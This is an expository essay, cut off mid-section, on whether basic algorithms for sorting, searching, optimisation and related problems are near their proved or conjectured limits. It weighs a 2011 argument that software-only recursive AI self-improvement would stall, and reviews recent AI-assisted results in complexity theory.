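# Are the Basic Algorithms for Search and Optimisation Close to Their Theoretical Limits?

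## The argument that basic algorithms have little room left

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as sorting a list, multiplying two numbers or finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Search algorithms go through a set of possibilities to find one that meets some condition, and optimisation algorithms find the best one, or at least a good one. Computer scientists have spent decades looking for faster algorithms of both kinds and trying to prove that, for certain problems, nothing much faster can exist. Such proofs are part of computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Researchers have proved limits for some problems and conjectured limits for many more.

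The limits matter to the debate about whether artificial intelligence could repeatedly improve itself. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more capable successor. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) calls this process recursive self-improvement and distinguishes it from ordinary improvement because the system also gets better at improving itself. In some versions, the AI stays on the same hardware but rewrites its own code to run faster, then uses the extra speed to find the next rewrite. If the algorithms underlying that code are already about as fast as they can be, this process would stall early.

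### The argument of 2011

A compact statement of this objection comes from LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. It appears in the comments on *What To Do*, a post by the user XiXiDu about a blog entry that the mathematician John Baez had published on 24 April 2011. One commenter, who described the subject as near their own field, complained that forecasts of explosive self-improvement assume very large gains from software, and that such gains run into limits most theorists believe in. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument goes like this:

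1. An AI that wants to improve itself quickly will want to speed up the basic procedures it runs all the time.
2. For many of these procedures people already have algorithms close to the best possible, on typical inputs as well as on the worst ones.
3. Many other useful tasks, including some that come up in designing chips and managing memory, are problems for which most theorists think no fast exact algorithm exists.
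4. Nobody, however intelligent, can make an algorithm faster than the best possible.
5. So rewriting software will carry the AI only a limited way, and it will need better hardware too.
6. Better hardware is slow to get. The AI would need people to give it access to chip factories, or would need advanced nanotechnology of its own, and chip design is itself full of hard computational problems.

The commenter's conclusion was that fast self-improvement driven mainly by software is unlikely on ordinary computers.

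Premise 4 is true by definition. The argument depends mostly on premises 2 and 3, and on the inference from them to premise 5. Even if many procedures are near their limits, the ones that use most of an AI's computing time may not be. Another participant in the thread made roughly this point.

People sometimes confuse the 2011 argument with a related, better-known one, which says that most tasks an intelligent agent faces are computationally hard, so a much smarter agent can solve only slightly larger problems and will have only a slightly greater effect on the world. The essayist Gwern reconstructs this better-known argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI* in order to attack it. It concerns what an AI could accomplish, while the narrower 2011 argument concerns how much faster an AI could make its own code.

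### How to measure the speed of an algorithm

Computer scientists measure an algorithm's running time by the number of basic steps it takes, as a function of the input's size, n. For sorting, n is the number of items in the list. Unless they specify otherwise, they mean the running time in the worst case, which is the input of size n that takes the most steps.

In sorting, for example, a simple method compares every item with every other, which takes about n² steps for a list of n items. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results. It takes about log n halvings (to base 2) to reach single items, and the merging at each level takes about n steps, so the total is about n log n. The table gives the number of steps for both methods at two list sizes, with the time they would take on a machine that performs a billion steps per second. The last row shows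 the results for merge sort if each of its steps took 100 times as long.

| Steps needed | n = 1,000 | n = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 1 million (1 millisecond) | 10¹⁸ (about 32 years) |
| n log n | about 10,000 (0.01 milliseconds) | about 30 billion (30 seconds) |
| 100 × n log n | about 1 million (1 millisecond) | about 3 trillion (50 minutes) |

The better method is 100 times faster than the naive one at a thousand items, and about 33 million times faster at a billion. A clumsy version of the better method that runs 100 times slower would have no advantage at a thousand items, and at 100 items it would be more than six times slower than the naive method. At a billion items the slowdown hardly matters, because the clumsy version is still more than 300,000 times faster.

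An asymptotic comparison considers only how running time grows as n becomes very large. It drops the constant factor, so the second and third rows of the table count as the same. This is a sensible convention for comparing ideas, since constants depend on the machine and the programmer's skill, but it is a poor guide to choosing which program to run. Yampolskiy also warns that the notation can hide constants large enough to change which algorithm is faster in practice. Lipton (2011), in *Testing Galactic Algorithms*, uses "galactic" for the extreme cases, algorithms whose running times are respectable in theory but so long in practice that nobody is likely ever to use them.

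Worst-case step counts can also be a poor guide to speed in practice. Quicksort, another sorting method, takes about n² steps on its worst inputs, while merge sort never needs more than about n log n. But as Gwern points out, quicksort is usually faster, because those inputs are rare unless an adversary supplies them.

### Upper and lower bounds

Finding an algorithm for a problem establishes an upper bound on the time the problem needs. For example, the school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes n² small products. A faster method splits each number into a front half and a back half, a and b for one number and c and d for the other. Computing ac, ad, bc and bd separately takes four half-sized products and saves nothing. But the method needs only the sum ad + bc, which equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd. Since it needs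 ac and bd anyway, three half-sized products are enough. Repeating this on the halves, and on the halves of those, reduces the count to about n^1.59. For thousand-digit numbers, that is about 57,000 small products instead of a million.

People multiplied by the school method for centuries before anyone found a faster one, which shows why lower bounds, running times that no algorithm can beat, are so much harder to establish. To prove one, a mathematician has to account for every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet, as Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review* explains for a famous case. The easiest lower bounds come from the size of the input. If the answer depends on all n² entries of a square table of numbers, any method needs at least about n² steps to read them.

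The gap between the best upper bound and the best lower bound is the headroom, the factor by which known methods might still improve. A large gap can mean that a much faster algorithm remains to be found, or that the known algorithm is already the best and nobody has proved it.

### Problems that are easy to check and hard to solve

For the harder examples in the 2011 argument, theorists rely on a different kind of limit. A running time is polynomial if it grows like a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and theorists treat "polynomial" as roughly equivalent to "feasible". The alternative is often exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. When n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

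P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. Given a tour, it is easy to add up the distances and check that the total is less than, say, 1,000 kilometres. Finding such a tour is harder. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ different tours of twenty cities, and a computer that examined a billion per second would need almost two years to try them all. Some exact methods are faster than trying every tour, but none runs in polynomial time on all inputs.

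A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. NP-complete problems are the NP-hard problems that are also in NP. So a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would show that P and NP are the same class.

Most theorists believe that the two classes differ, written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. In polls of researchers printed in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74*, 61% of respondents held this belief in 2002 and 83% in 2012, and in both years about one in nine of those believers admitted to some doubt. Scott Aaronson, in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, names Lipton, an accomplished complexity theorist, as a public agnostic. In *P vs. NP for Dummies*, Aaronson describes P versus NP as the "flagship example" of a huge class of questions about what computers can feasibly do. A variant about algorithms that only have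 to work on most inputs is just as hard to resolve.

NP-hardness concerns exact answers on the worst inputs, and a problem can become much easier when either condition is relaxed. Gwern notes that researchers have solved travelling salesman instances of up to 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the best possible length.

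A participant in the LessWrong thread objected that in optimisation people are usually happy to get close to the best answer, or just to beat earlier guesses. The commenter replied that approximation has limits too. For some NP-hard problems, getting close to the optimum is as hard as reaching it. For others, such as set cover (choosing the fewest groups that together include everyone), an approximation method from the 1970s is already the best possible if P ≠ NP. Both sides have a point, and the answer varies from problem to problem. Aaronson, in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, grants that people often need only a better solution than their competitors', but adds that insisting on the optimum tends to lead them to the hard instances.

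### The examples

The commenter's clearest example is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. Euclid's method, more than two thousand years old, divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is 0. For 1,071 and 462 the remainders are 147, 21 and 0, and the last nonzero remainder, 21, is the answer. The number of divisions grows only in proportion to the number of digits, and the commenter regarded the best modern versions as near optimal in a strong sense.

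Linear programming fits the argument less well. It means choosing quantities to maximise a total within limits, where each quantity adds to the total and counts against the limits in proportion to its size. An example is deciding how much of each product a factory should make from a fixed supply of labour and steel. The commenter called the known algorithms close to optimal "in many ways" but admitted that the situation was more complicated. Gwern makes the opposite point using the simplex algorithm, the standard method for these problems, which looks forbiddingly slow in the worst case but finishes in reasonable time in practice. For linear programming, theory is a poor guide to whether an algorithm will be fast or slow in practice.

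The fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies, also makes it possible to multiply very large numbers much faster than with the school method. The commenter saw this as an unexpected speed-up of a long-standing basic process, but thought known bounds left little room for further improvement. However, the bounds available in 2011 covered only restricted kinds of algorithm.

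The argument from determinants is easy to follow, but it is weaker than it looks. A determinant is a single number computed from an n-by-n table, and among other things it shows whether a set of linear equations has exactly one solution. The textbook method takes about n³ steps, the best theoretical method in 2011 took slightly less than n^2.4, and reading the table takes n². The commenter concluded that there was not much room left, but because 2.4 and 2 are exponents, the difference for a table with 10,000 rows is a factor of about 40 if the constants are equal. As the commenter knew, the constants are far from equal, since the theoretical record depended on a matrix multiplication method that nobody uses because its constant is so large.

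The remaining examples are the NP-hard ones. Versions of the travelling salesman problem come up in circuit layout. Graph colouring, which means colouring the points in a network so that no two linked points match, comes up in memory allocation. Each point is a value in a program, a link joins two values that are needed at the same time, and each colour is a memory slot, so using fewer colours saves memory. An AI redesigning its chips or its memory management would encounter these problems.

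### What the commenter conceded

The commenter gave away a good deal. An AI would not have to solve every instance of an NP-complete problem, only the ones that come up, and those are likely to have regularities that make them easier. P ≠ NP might also be true and hardly matter, if there were an algorithm just barely slower than polynomial with a small constant. Quantum computers, which exploit quantum physics to carry out certain calculations much faster, might let an AI sidestep almost all of these limits. (Most specialists doubt that they can solve NP-complete problems efficiently.)

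When a participant pointed to five decades of large algorithmic gains, the commenter agreed that some problems, such as testing whether a number is prime, had turned out to lie in P when few would have guessed it in the early 1970s. The commenter also agreed that programmers had made some practical software much faster without changing its asymptotic running time. This second concession weakens the argument more than the commenter seems to have noticed, because software can get faster even when its algorithm is already at its theoretical limit.

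The commenter concluded that the limits make fast self-improvement much less likely but not impossible, and acknowledged that people may be biased towards thinking their own field bears on the big questions.

### Three claims that tend to merge

At different points in the thread the commenter defended three separate claims, and moved between them without marking the change.

One version of the argument is that the basic algorithms are asymptotically optimal, so nobody will find a method whose running time grows more slowly. This is a mathematical claim that only a proof can settle, though a conjecture can support it.

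Another claim is that little practical speed is left to gain. Neither claim implies the other. Suppose that n log n is the best possible growth for some task and the only available program is the clumsy one in the table's last row. The algorithm is asymptotically optimal, but a programmer can still make the program 100 times faster by removing the clumsiness. Conversely, the best known method for a problem may be far from any proved limit while every improvement on it is galactic, so that theoretical progress never speeds up a real program. Finding out how much practical speed remains requires timing programs on real inputs.

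Yampolskiy illustrates how gains in practical speed could run out by imagining a program that optimises code and is applied to itself. It might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second and nothing after a few more. However, this program only tidies up code. The largest gains could come from replacing one algorithm with another, which it never does.

The remaining claim is that even where faster algorithms exist, people may find them too slowly or too unpredictably to produce them on demand. When the others argued that there was plenty of room for improvement, the commenter replied that the issue was whether the improvement would come quickly. They imagined an AI working for thousands of hours on factoring, the task of splitting a whole number into primes, and ending up with a very difficult proof that the existing methods were already about as good as any.

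People can also badly underestimate how much algorithms will improve, as the history of factoring shows. When a 129-digit number called RSA-129 became a public challenge in 1977, the estimated time to factor it was more than a million billion years. A team factored it in 1994, largely because mathematicians had found better algorithms. But in 1977 nobody could have said when those algorithms would come, or how much work it would take to find them. An AI that depends on software alone would need such gains on demand, for problems it picks in advance and with an amount of work it can predict.

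## Limits that have been proved

### Reading the input

The easiest lower bound to prove is the time it takes to read the input. For example, finding the largest number in an unsorted list of n entries takes at least about n steps.

This bound is crude, but it shows that near-linear algorithms, whose running times are n multiplied by a few logarithms, are almost optimal. When n is a billion, log n (to base 2, as throughout) is about 30, so a method that takes n log n steps is at most about 30 times slower than the best possible one, ignoring constant factors. When n is a trillion, it is at most about 40 times slower.

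The size of the output also sets a limit. The product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries, so computing it takes at least about n² operations. The computer scientists Alman and Li describe this as the only known lower bound on how fast the work must grow. A preprint OpenAI released on 24 November 2026 would change that if it is right. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that the preprint puts the exponent of n at 9/4 rather than 2 and comes with a partial machine check.

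Algorithms for finding greatest common divisors, the LessWrong commenter's clearest example, are fairly close to the proved limit. Euclid's method with long division takes about n² digit operations on two n-digit numbers. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage found a way to do most of the computation with fast multiplication, in about the time needed for log n multiplications of n-digit numbers. The best multiplication methods take roughly n log n steps, so the total is about n(log n)². Any method needs n steps to read the numbers, so for million-digit numbers a better algorithm could be at most about 400 times faster, ignoring constant factors.

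So the commenter was right that the growth rate has little room to improve. "Near optimal in a strong sense" goes too far, because a factor of 400 is large for a programmer and nobody has proved that any of it can't be eliminated. The comparison also assumes a machine that takes one step at a time. Nobody knows whether many processors working together could find a greatest common divisor dramatically faster.

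### Sorting

Merge sort is much closer to a proved limit, which applies to algorithms that sort only by comparing items in pairs. A list of n different items can arrive in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and each order needs a different rearrangement, so the algorithm has to distinguish them all. Since each comparison has two possible results, k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. Three items have six orders and two comparisons can distinguish only four, so sorting three items takes three comparisons in the worst case. In general, 2ᵏ must be at least n!, which makes k at least about n log n − 1.44n. The same limit holds for the average number of comparisons over all orders.

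For a billion items, the limit is about 28.5 billion comparisons, and merge sort never uses more than about 28.9 billion, which is less than 2% above the limit.

Radix sort gets below the limit because it never compares two items. It distributes numbers into piles by their last digit, gathers the piles in order, and repeats with the next digit. The list 32, 41, 12, 21 becomes 41, 21, 32, 12 after one pass and 12, 21, 32, 41 after two. Computers use bigger digits. A program that treats a 32-bit number as four digits, each with 256 possible values, can sort a billion such numbers in four passes. It handles each number about twice per pass, which takes about 8 billion simple steps in total. The counting argument does not apply here because looking at a digit has 256 possible results, while a comparison has two.

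Radix sort loses its advantage when the numbers are long, because it needs more passes. In 2002, Yijie Han and Mikkel Thorup published a randomised method that sorts n whole numbers in about n√(log log n) steps, provided each number fits in a single machine word, however long the word is. For a billion numbers, √(log log n) is about 2.2. Nobody knows whether this factor can be removed.

Every lower bound is proved for a particular model of computation, which specifies exactly which steps an algorithm may take and how much each one counts towards the total. In the comparison model, an algorithm can only compare items, not look inside them, but a programmer who knows that the items are whole numbers can ignore that restriction. An AI rewriting its own code could do the same, and it could also change how the code stores its data to reduce the amount of sorting needed.

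### Searching by queries

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the target, and repeating. It needs about 30 comparisons for a billion entries. That is the minimum for any method that relies only on yes-or-no comparisons, since k answers distinguish at most 2ᵏ positions. But if the entries are numbers spread evenly over a range, a program can estimate where the target should be, the way people open a dictionary near the right letter. This takes about log log n looks on average for n entries, or roughly five for a billion.

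Searching is much slower when there is no order to exploit. Suppose a function returns 1 for exactly one of its N possible inputs, and the only way to learn about the function is to query it by choosing an input and seeing the result. Each failed query eliminates only one candidate, so an ordinary computer needs about N queries in the worst case and N/2 on average.

In 1996 Lov Grover showed that a quantum computer can find the one correct candidate among N with about √N queries. It can hold all N candidates at once, each with an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability of seeing that candidate when someone measures the machine. All the amplitudes start at 1/√N. In each round, one query flips the sign of the correct candidate's amplitude, and a second operation reflects every amplitude about the average. Together, these steps raise the correct amplitude by about 2/√N at first.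 After about 0.79√N rounds, that amplitude is close to 1, and a measurement almost certainly gives the right answer. For a trillion candidates, this takes about 785,000 queries, while an ordinary computer needs 500 billion on average.

Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani had already proved that the number of queries a quantum algorithm needs to search N candidates must grow at least as fast as √N. They considered an algorithm that makes T queries to a function that returns 0 everywhere. The algorithm has to spread its queries over N candidates, so at least one candidate receives only a small share of them. Changing the function's value for that candidate alters the algorithm's final state by at most an amount proportional to T/√N. If T is much smaller than √N, the algorithm cannot reliably distinguish the two functions. In 1999 Christof Zalka showed that the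 constant factor in Grover's algorithm is also the best possible.

The commenter conceded too much for this kind of search in saying that quantum computers might let an AI sidestep almost all the limits. With 100 yes-or-no variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and Grover's method still takes about 10¹⁵ rounds. However, the proof applies only to algorithms that have no information about the function except what they get by evaluating it. A program that can read the conditions the variables have to meet may be able to rule out huge numbers of combinations at a time, even on an ordinary computer.

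### Optimising by queries

Similar limits exist for optimisation. A function is convex if it is bowl-shaped, so that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. It is smooth if its slope never changes faster than some fixed rate L. An algorithm starts at a distance R from the function's lowest point. At each step, it learns the function's value and slope at its current point and uses them to choose the next point.

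Gradient descent, the simplest method, always steps in the steepest downhill direction. After k steps, its error (the amount by which its result exceeds the minimum) is at most LR²/(2k). In 1983 Yurii Nesterov published a method that adds a kind of momentum, so that each step partly continues the previous one. Its error is at most 2LR²/(k + 1)². Guaranteeing an error below a millionth of LR² may take 500,000 steps with gradient descent and about 1,400 with Nesterov's method.

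Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin proved in the 1970s that no method of this kind can make the guaranteed error shrink faster than 1/k². The hard cases are functions whose variables form a long chain, where each query reveals only one more link. Later work closed the remaining gap, which was a constant factor. Donghwan Kim and Jeffrey Fessler found a method in 2016 with half the guaranteed error of Nesterov's, and a year later Yoel Drori proved that no such method can improve on that guarantee. In the example, the limit is about 1,000 steps, which an existing method already reaches.

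Few optimisation results are this complete, but the conditions are narrow. The proof requires more variables than steps. With only a few variables, other methods can reach high accuracy in far fewer queries. The function must also be convex, unlike the functions that people minimise when they train neural networks.

Without convexity, minimising a function is infeasible in the worst case. Suppose a function has ten variables, each between 0 and 1, and the only guarantee is that its value cannot change by more than twice the largest change in any variable. Getting within 0.01 of the minimum can then take about 10²⁰ queries. People nevertheless train networks with billions of variables, so the functions that come up in practice must be much easier than the worst ones.

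### No free lunch

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published a result that seems to limit all optimisation. All methods that never repeat a query perform equally well when averaged over every possible function from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of values. On this average, a sophisticated optimiser is no better than picking untried inputs at random.

A small case shows why. Three cards lie face down, each with a 0 or a 1 on it, and a method turns them over one at a time to find a 1. Of the eight possible arrangements, four have a 1 on whichever card the method turns over first. Of the other four, two have a 1 on whichever card it turns over next, and of the last two, one has a 1 on the remaining card. Every method therefore finds a 1 on its first card in four arrangements, by its second in six and by its third in seven.

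The theorem has little bearing on real problems because it averages over all functions equally, and the overwhelming majority of them have no pattern. In that average, the values a method has already computed give no information about the rest. Real problems have structure. For example, swapping two stops on a delivery route usually changes its length only slightly. Nesterov's method beats gradient descent on the hardest smooth convex functions without contradicting the theorem, since such functions are a negligible fraction of all functions. Later authors showed that the result holds for a smaller set of functions exactly when the set stays the same however the inputs are reshuffled. Very few sets of interest meet this condition.

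### General computation

Some proved limits apply to all algorithms, unlike those so far, which depend on restricting what an algorithm can see or do. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems when given more time, so some problems have an n³ algorithm but no n² algorithm. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who can force a win in chess generalised to an n-by-n board takes exponential time. But these methods have not produced a strong limit for any of the commenter's examples, including the travelling salesman problem and graph colouring.

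For problems like those, theorists usually try to prove limits on Boolean circuits, networks of gates that each combine two bits into one. A program that takes T steps on inputs of a given size can be turned into a circuit with not many more than T gates, so a limit on circuits is also a limit on programs. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that most functions of n bits need about 2ⁿ/n gates, because there are far more functions than small circuits. His argument does not identify any of these hard functions.

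For specific functions in NP, the proved lower bounds on circuit size were tiny. Norbert Blum proved a bound of 3n gates for n input bits in 1984, and by 2022 Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang had raised the record to about 3.1n. Nobody could rule out a circuit that solves the travelling salesman problem with four gates per input bit. A preprint from November 2026 may have changed this slightly. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a claimed bound, not yet verified, that grows just faster than n for checking whether a list contains duplicates.

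This wide gap may exist only because limits are hard to prove, and in the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a reason for this. If a large family of known techniques could prove strong circuit bounds, those techniques would also provide a way to break codes that cryptographers believe are secure.

### The permanent

Arithmetic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers, are somewhat easier for mathematicians to analyse. A central problem is computing the permanent, a relative of the determinant. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the permanent adds up the same products as the determinant but with every sign positive. This change seems to make the permanent much harder to compute. The determinant takes polynomial time, while the best known methods for the permanent take about 2ⁿ steps for a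 table with n rows and n columns. A proof that the permanent needs more than polynomially many gates would settle the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP.

Strong results exist for restricted circuits. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) uses recent work to show that polynomial-size circuits cannot compute the permanent if their depth, the number of gates on the longest path through the circuit, stays fixed as n grows. When the order of multiplication matters, so that xy differs from yx, the best bound stayed at n log n for decades, until *A Quadratic Lower Bound for Noncommutative Circuits* (2026) raised it to order n². Without such restrictions, bounds for specific polynomials are rare, according to *Arithmetic circuit lower bounds from sumset expansion* (2026). The main exceptions come from Volker Strassen and Walter Baur, who found polynomials of degree r in n variables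 that need about n log r gates.

At the start of August 2026, OpenAI released a lower bound for unrestricted circuits that compute the permanent. It is one of ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, all from an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model. According to the statement quoted by Guo (2026) in *An $n^2\log\log n$ Lower Bound for Permanent Circuits with Valid Division*, a circuit without division needs at least (n²/144)(log log n − 3) gates when n is at least 65,536.

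OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, a walkthrough written by a model, outlines the proof. If a circuit computes the permanent with L multiplications, another circuit can compute its rates of change with respect to all n² entries with at most 3L. Each multiplication used to write down a system of equations can at most double the number of separate solutions. For example, three squarings produce x⁸, and x⁸ = 1 has eight complex solutions. The new step is to fill in the matrix so that the rates of change become a system of about n²/48 equations with (d − 1) to the power n²/48 solutions, where d is about a quarter of log n. 3L must therefore be at least (n²/48) log(d − 1), which gives the bound.

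For any matrix that could physically exist, this bound is weaker than the limit from reading the input. When n is 65,536, log log n is 4, so the bound is n²/144, while the matrix has n² entries. Guo calculates that the bound exceeds an elementary bound of n²/2 only when n is greater than 2 to the power 2⁷⁵. The result is interesting only because the bound grows faster than the size of the input.

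Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, wrote that this result excited him more than the other nine. Two commenters on his blog were unimpressed. One pointed out that Baur and Strassen had proved a slightly stronger growth rate for other polynomials in the 1980s, and that the new proof applies their method. The other added that the argument does not distinguish the permanent from some easily computed polynomials, so it is unlikely to lead to a proof that the permanent is hard to compute. Aaronson asked why, then, the bound for such a famous problem had stayed at n² for decades. He was told that people had been working on a different question, how large a determinant has to be to express the permanent, and he replied that if known techniques were enough, humanity was to blame for the delay.

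OpenAI also released a bound for formulas, which are circuits that cannot reuse an intermediate result. This one is meaningful at ordinary sizes. For n of at least 32, the matrix entries must appear in the formula at least n⁴/(128 log n) times in total. If the matrix has 1,000 rows, its million entries must appear at least about 780 million times. *A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent*, a paper on Anthropic's website, proves a bound with the same growth rate using a different construction.

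The checking is good but incomplete. OpenAI's model translated all ten arguments into Lean, a language in which software can verify each step, and Quartz (2026) reported that the files contain no unproved steps. OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the results. Mowshowitz warns in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Lean proofs do not guarantee that what was proved matches what is claimed, so someone still has to compare the formal statements with the claims.

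Guo reproduces the main construction, extends the bound to circuits with division, and uses a later OpenAI manuscript to get a bound that grows as n² log n. AI systems wrote the proofs in Guo's preprint and AI models reviewed them, so it is not an independent human check. The version of the n² log n bound that relies on machine-checked statements exceeds n²/2 only once n has about 18,000 digits.

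### Optimal algorithms and problems without one

In 1973, Leonid Levin described an asymptotically optimal algorithm for a large class of problems, those where a program can check a proposed solution, such as factoring. His method runs every possible program at the same time and checks whatever they print. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the running time. If the best program for factoring is 1,000 bits long and takes T steps, it gets about 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the total time, so Levin's method finishes after about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × T steps, plus the time for checking.

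The factor 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹, but it does not depend on the number being factored, so asymptotic notation drops it. If P = NP, Levin's method already finds solutions to NP-complete problems in polynomial time whenever they exist, but it is useless in practice. In 2002 Marcus Hutter reduced the multiplier to 5 for a broad class of problems by searching for proofs that a program is correct and fast, but his method has an astronomically long fixed start-up time. Both methods are extreme galactic algorithms.

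Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest algorithm, so the premise that nobody can beat the best possible algorithm does not apply to them. For any program that solves such a problem, another solves it exponentially faster on all but finitely many inputs, a third is exponentially faster than that, and so on without end. Levin's method rules this out for problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and Blum constructed his examples specially for the proof. There is no general procedure for getting from one program in the sequence to the next, so even when a faster program is known to exist, an AI might have no reliable way to find it.

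## Limits that rest on unproved conjectures

For most of the problems in the 2011 argument, nobody can prove a useful limit, so theorists conjecture that the known algorithms for a few heavily studied problems are nearly the best possible. They then look for reductions, which turn one problem into another so that a limit on the first implies a limit on the second. The result is a conditional lower bound, which is guaranteed only if the conjecture is true. In October 2026, AI models found algorithms that appear to refute four of the most widely used conjectures.

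### What P ≠ NP would rule out

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves the travelling salesman problem, graph colouring or any other NP-hard problem exactly on all inputs. An exponential algorithm could still be fast on large inputs. For example, one that takes 2^(n/1000) steps would finish in about a second at n = 30,000 on a machine that performs a billion steps per second.

P ≠ NP also places no limit on how fast problems in P can be solved. Sorting, greatest common divisors, linear programming and the calculations inside a neural network all have polynomial-time algorithms, and P ≠ NP leaves open whether the best ones take n³ steps or n. So it supports premise 3 of the 2011 argument, about hard problems in chip design and memory management, but not premise 2, about the procedures programs run constantly.

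### Conjectures about specific running times

Satisfiability is the standard NP-complete problem. The input is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the task is to set each variable to true or false so that at least one part of every clause holds. In 3-SAT each clause has at most three parts, and in k-SAT at most k. Trying every assignment of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps.

People have improved on this slowly. Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer reached about 1.618ⁿ steps for 3-SAT in 1985, Uwe Schöning reached about 1.334ⁿ in 1999, and by 2019 the record was about 1.307ⁿ. For 100 variables, these are roughly 8 × 10²⁰, 3 × 10¹² and 4 × 10¹¹ steps, so the two decades after Schöning's result cut the number of steps for that size by less than a factor of ten.

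In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least about 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ above zero, which would mean that the base of the exponential cannot fall all the way to 1. This is the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Under the strong version (SETH), for every base below 2, even 1.9999, there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT that fast, so exhaustive search is nearly optimal once the clauses are long enough. The LessWrong commenter relied on ETH to argue that algorithms for graph colouring and the travelling salesman problem have severely limited room for improvement.

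Two more conjectures concern problems in P. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. Sorting the list and then, for each number, moving two pointers inwards from the ends takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. The conjectures were that no algorithm improves either exponent, although one might save a smaller factor, such as a power of log n.

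### From satisfiability to orthogonal vectors

Ryan Williams published a reduction in 2005 that shows how a conjecture about exponential time can limit a problem that takes only n² steps. Two vectors of 0s and 1s are orthogonal if no position has a 1 in both. The orthogonal vectors problem is to decide whether two lists of N vectors contain an orthogonal pair, one from each list.

Splitting the variables of a formula with n variables and m clauses into two halves gives 2^(n/2) possible assignments for each half. Each of these assignments corresponds to a vector with one position per clause, which holds a 0 if the assignment already satisfies the clause and a 1 if it does not. For example, the clauses could be "w or y", "not w or x or z" and "not x or not y", with w and x in one half and y and z in the other.

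| w, x | Vector | y, z | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| false, false | 1 0 0 | false, false | 1 1 0 |
| false, true | 1 0 1 | false, true | 1 0 0 |
| true, false | 0 1 0 | true, false | 0 1 1 |
| true, true | 0 0 1 | true, true | 0 0 1 |

The vector for w true and x false is 0 1 0, and the vector for y and z both true is 0 0 1. They have no 1 in the same position, so one or both halves satisfy each clause, and together they satisfy the formula. With y true and z false the vector is 0 1 1, which shares a 1 with 0 1 0 in the second position because neither half satisfies the second clause. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when the lists contain an orthogonal pair.

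Each list has N = 2^(n/2) vectors, so comparing every pair takes about N² = 2ⁿ comparisons, which is no better than exhaustive search. A method that took N^1.9 steps, times a fixed power of the vector length, would solve satisfiability in about 2^(0.95n) steps, or 1.93ⁿ, times a power of m. SETH rules this out, and the same calculation works for any exponent below 2.

### Edit distance

The best-known consequence concerns edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. The textbook method fills in a table whose entry in row i, column j is the distance between the first i letters of one string and the first j letters of the other. Each entry depends only on three neighbouring entries, so two strings of length n take about n² steps. For two human genomes of 3 billion letters each, the table would have 9 × 10¹⁸ entries, and filling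 it in at a billion entries per second would take about 285 years.

In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk encoded each vector as a short string, so that turning one string into another takes fewer edits when their vectors are orthogonal. They joined these strings into two long ones whose edit distance shows whether any pair of vectors is orthogonal. An algorithm that computed edit distance in n^1.9 steps would therefore contradict SETH.

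This limit applies to exact answers on worst-case strings. When two strings differ in only k places, a method from the 1980s takes about kn steps. In 2020 Alexandr Andoni and Negev Shekel Nosatzki found a method that runs in almost linear time and estimates the distance to within a constant factor.

### The refutations of October 2026

The conjectures on 3SUM and shortest paths failed first. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams solve 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and all-pairs shortest paths in about n^2.9995. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the central algorithm, which they simplified and extended.

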